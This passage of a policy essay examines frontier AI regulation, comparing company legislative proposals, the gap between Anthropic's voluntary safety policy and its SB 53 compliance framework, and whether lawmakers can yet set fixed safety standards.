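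A law can remove this excuse by applying to all the companies at once. Anthropic's proposal would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would assess their models, and a government agency might assign highly rated evaluators at random to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic also describes ways the agency could block a dangerous release, but offers them as options for lawmakers. Anthropic has an interest in such a law because it already publishes risk reports, and its competitors would have to start writing them too.

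OpenAI's proposal would require a test by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a release. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the center could not block the release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The rule would bind every company equally, but only to the extent that the center had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

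A US law would still not bind some competitors, such as a Chinese developer that does no business in America. The federal government has also shown little interest in common rules. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

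### Why enforceable promises tend to shrink

Laws that mirror industry practice have a further problem, because companies can change the practice. Suppose promising a hacking filter earns Larkfield $500,000 in goodwill, but there is a one-in-five chance that the filter won't be ready and Larkfield will launch anyway. If breaking the promise costs nothing, Larkfield should make it. If Larkfield is sure to be fined $1 million for breaking it, the promise costs $200,000 on average and is still worth making. With a $3 million fine, the average cost rises to $600,000, so Larkfield does better to promise nothing, even though the higher fine was meant to make it keep its promise.

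Critics think Anthropic responded to SB 53 in this way. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulations |
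| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
| Safeguards | Maintain at least the current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons; delay development in some cases that depend on competitors | Risk tiers and an approach to safeguards, but nothing binding attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher |
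| Changes | Board approval and a record of the differences | A changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update |

Anthropic said its voluntary policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the document focused on the worst catastrophes, which it defines differently than California does. These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, but they don't explain why Anthropic should promise less about safeguards in the enforceable one. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", and other companies would do the same.

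OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, and wrote that its new framework was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

The critics' account is a little too simple. The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, which no longer lists nuclear or radiological weapons. Zhu also found that when Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, where the state can enforce them. Outsiders can't easily follow how that framework has changed, because Anthropic has withdrawn its first three versions. A single document would not have protected the pledge to pause, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic delete it as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

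The split between a company's voluntary policy and its legal framework matters more when the company breaks a promise it hasn't deleted. Anthropic let contractors use its models for months without the bioweapon filters. If Anthropic had promised those filters only in its voluntary policy, California could not fine it for failing to follow its legal framework, however serious the lapse.

A legal minimum would limit the damage, because Larkfield could not avoid the fine by leaving hacking out of its framework, but the company would still have a reason to promise nothing beyond the minimum. Lawmakers could require companies to put every safety promise they advertise into the enforceable document, but then companies might advertise fewer. It may be better to let companies publish ambitious goals without penalizing them for falling short, as long as the goals are clearly labeled as such and the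 minimum covers the most important safeguards.

### Is it too early for fixed standards?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, doubts that lawmakers can write good minimum standards yet. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead, and that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly describes safety practices as still at an early stage and calls for minimum standards that can evolve.

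Anthropic's record supports Ball. The company redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026 and revised the definition in April and again in July, admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a company with full access to its models needs three attempts in five months, a legislature would probably do worse, and would take longer to correct its mistakes. xAI's limit on dishonest answers was precise, but it relied on a test that was a poor measure of the danger the limit was meant to control.

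Waiting for stronger evidence also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this warning in its analysis of SB 53. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but replies that the companies' own attempts have gone badly, so she wants an independent body to write them.

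Ball's argument is also much stronger against some requirements than others. A legislature doesn't need to know the right threshold for hacking to require that a company state one, list every change to it and give 90 days' notice before raising it. It could pass those rules now and leave the threshold itself to a body that can revise it every few months.
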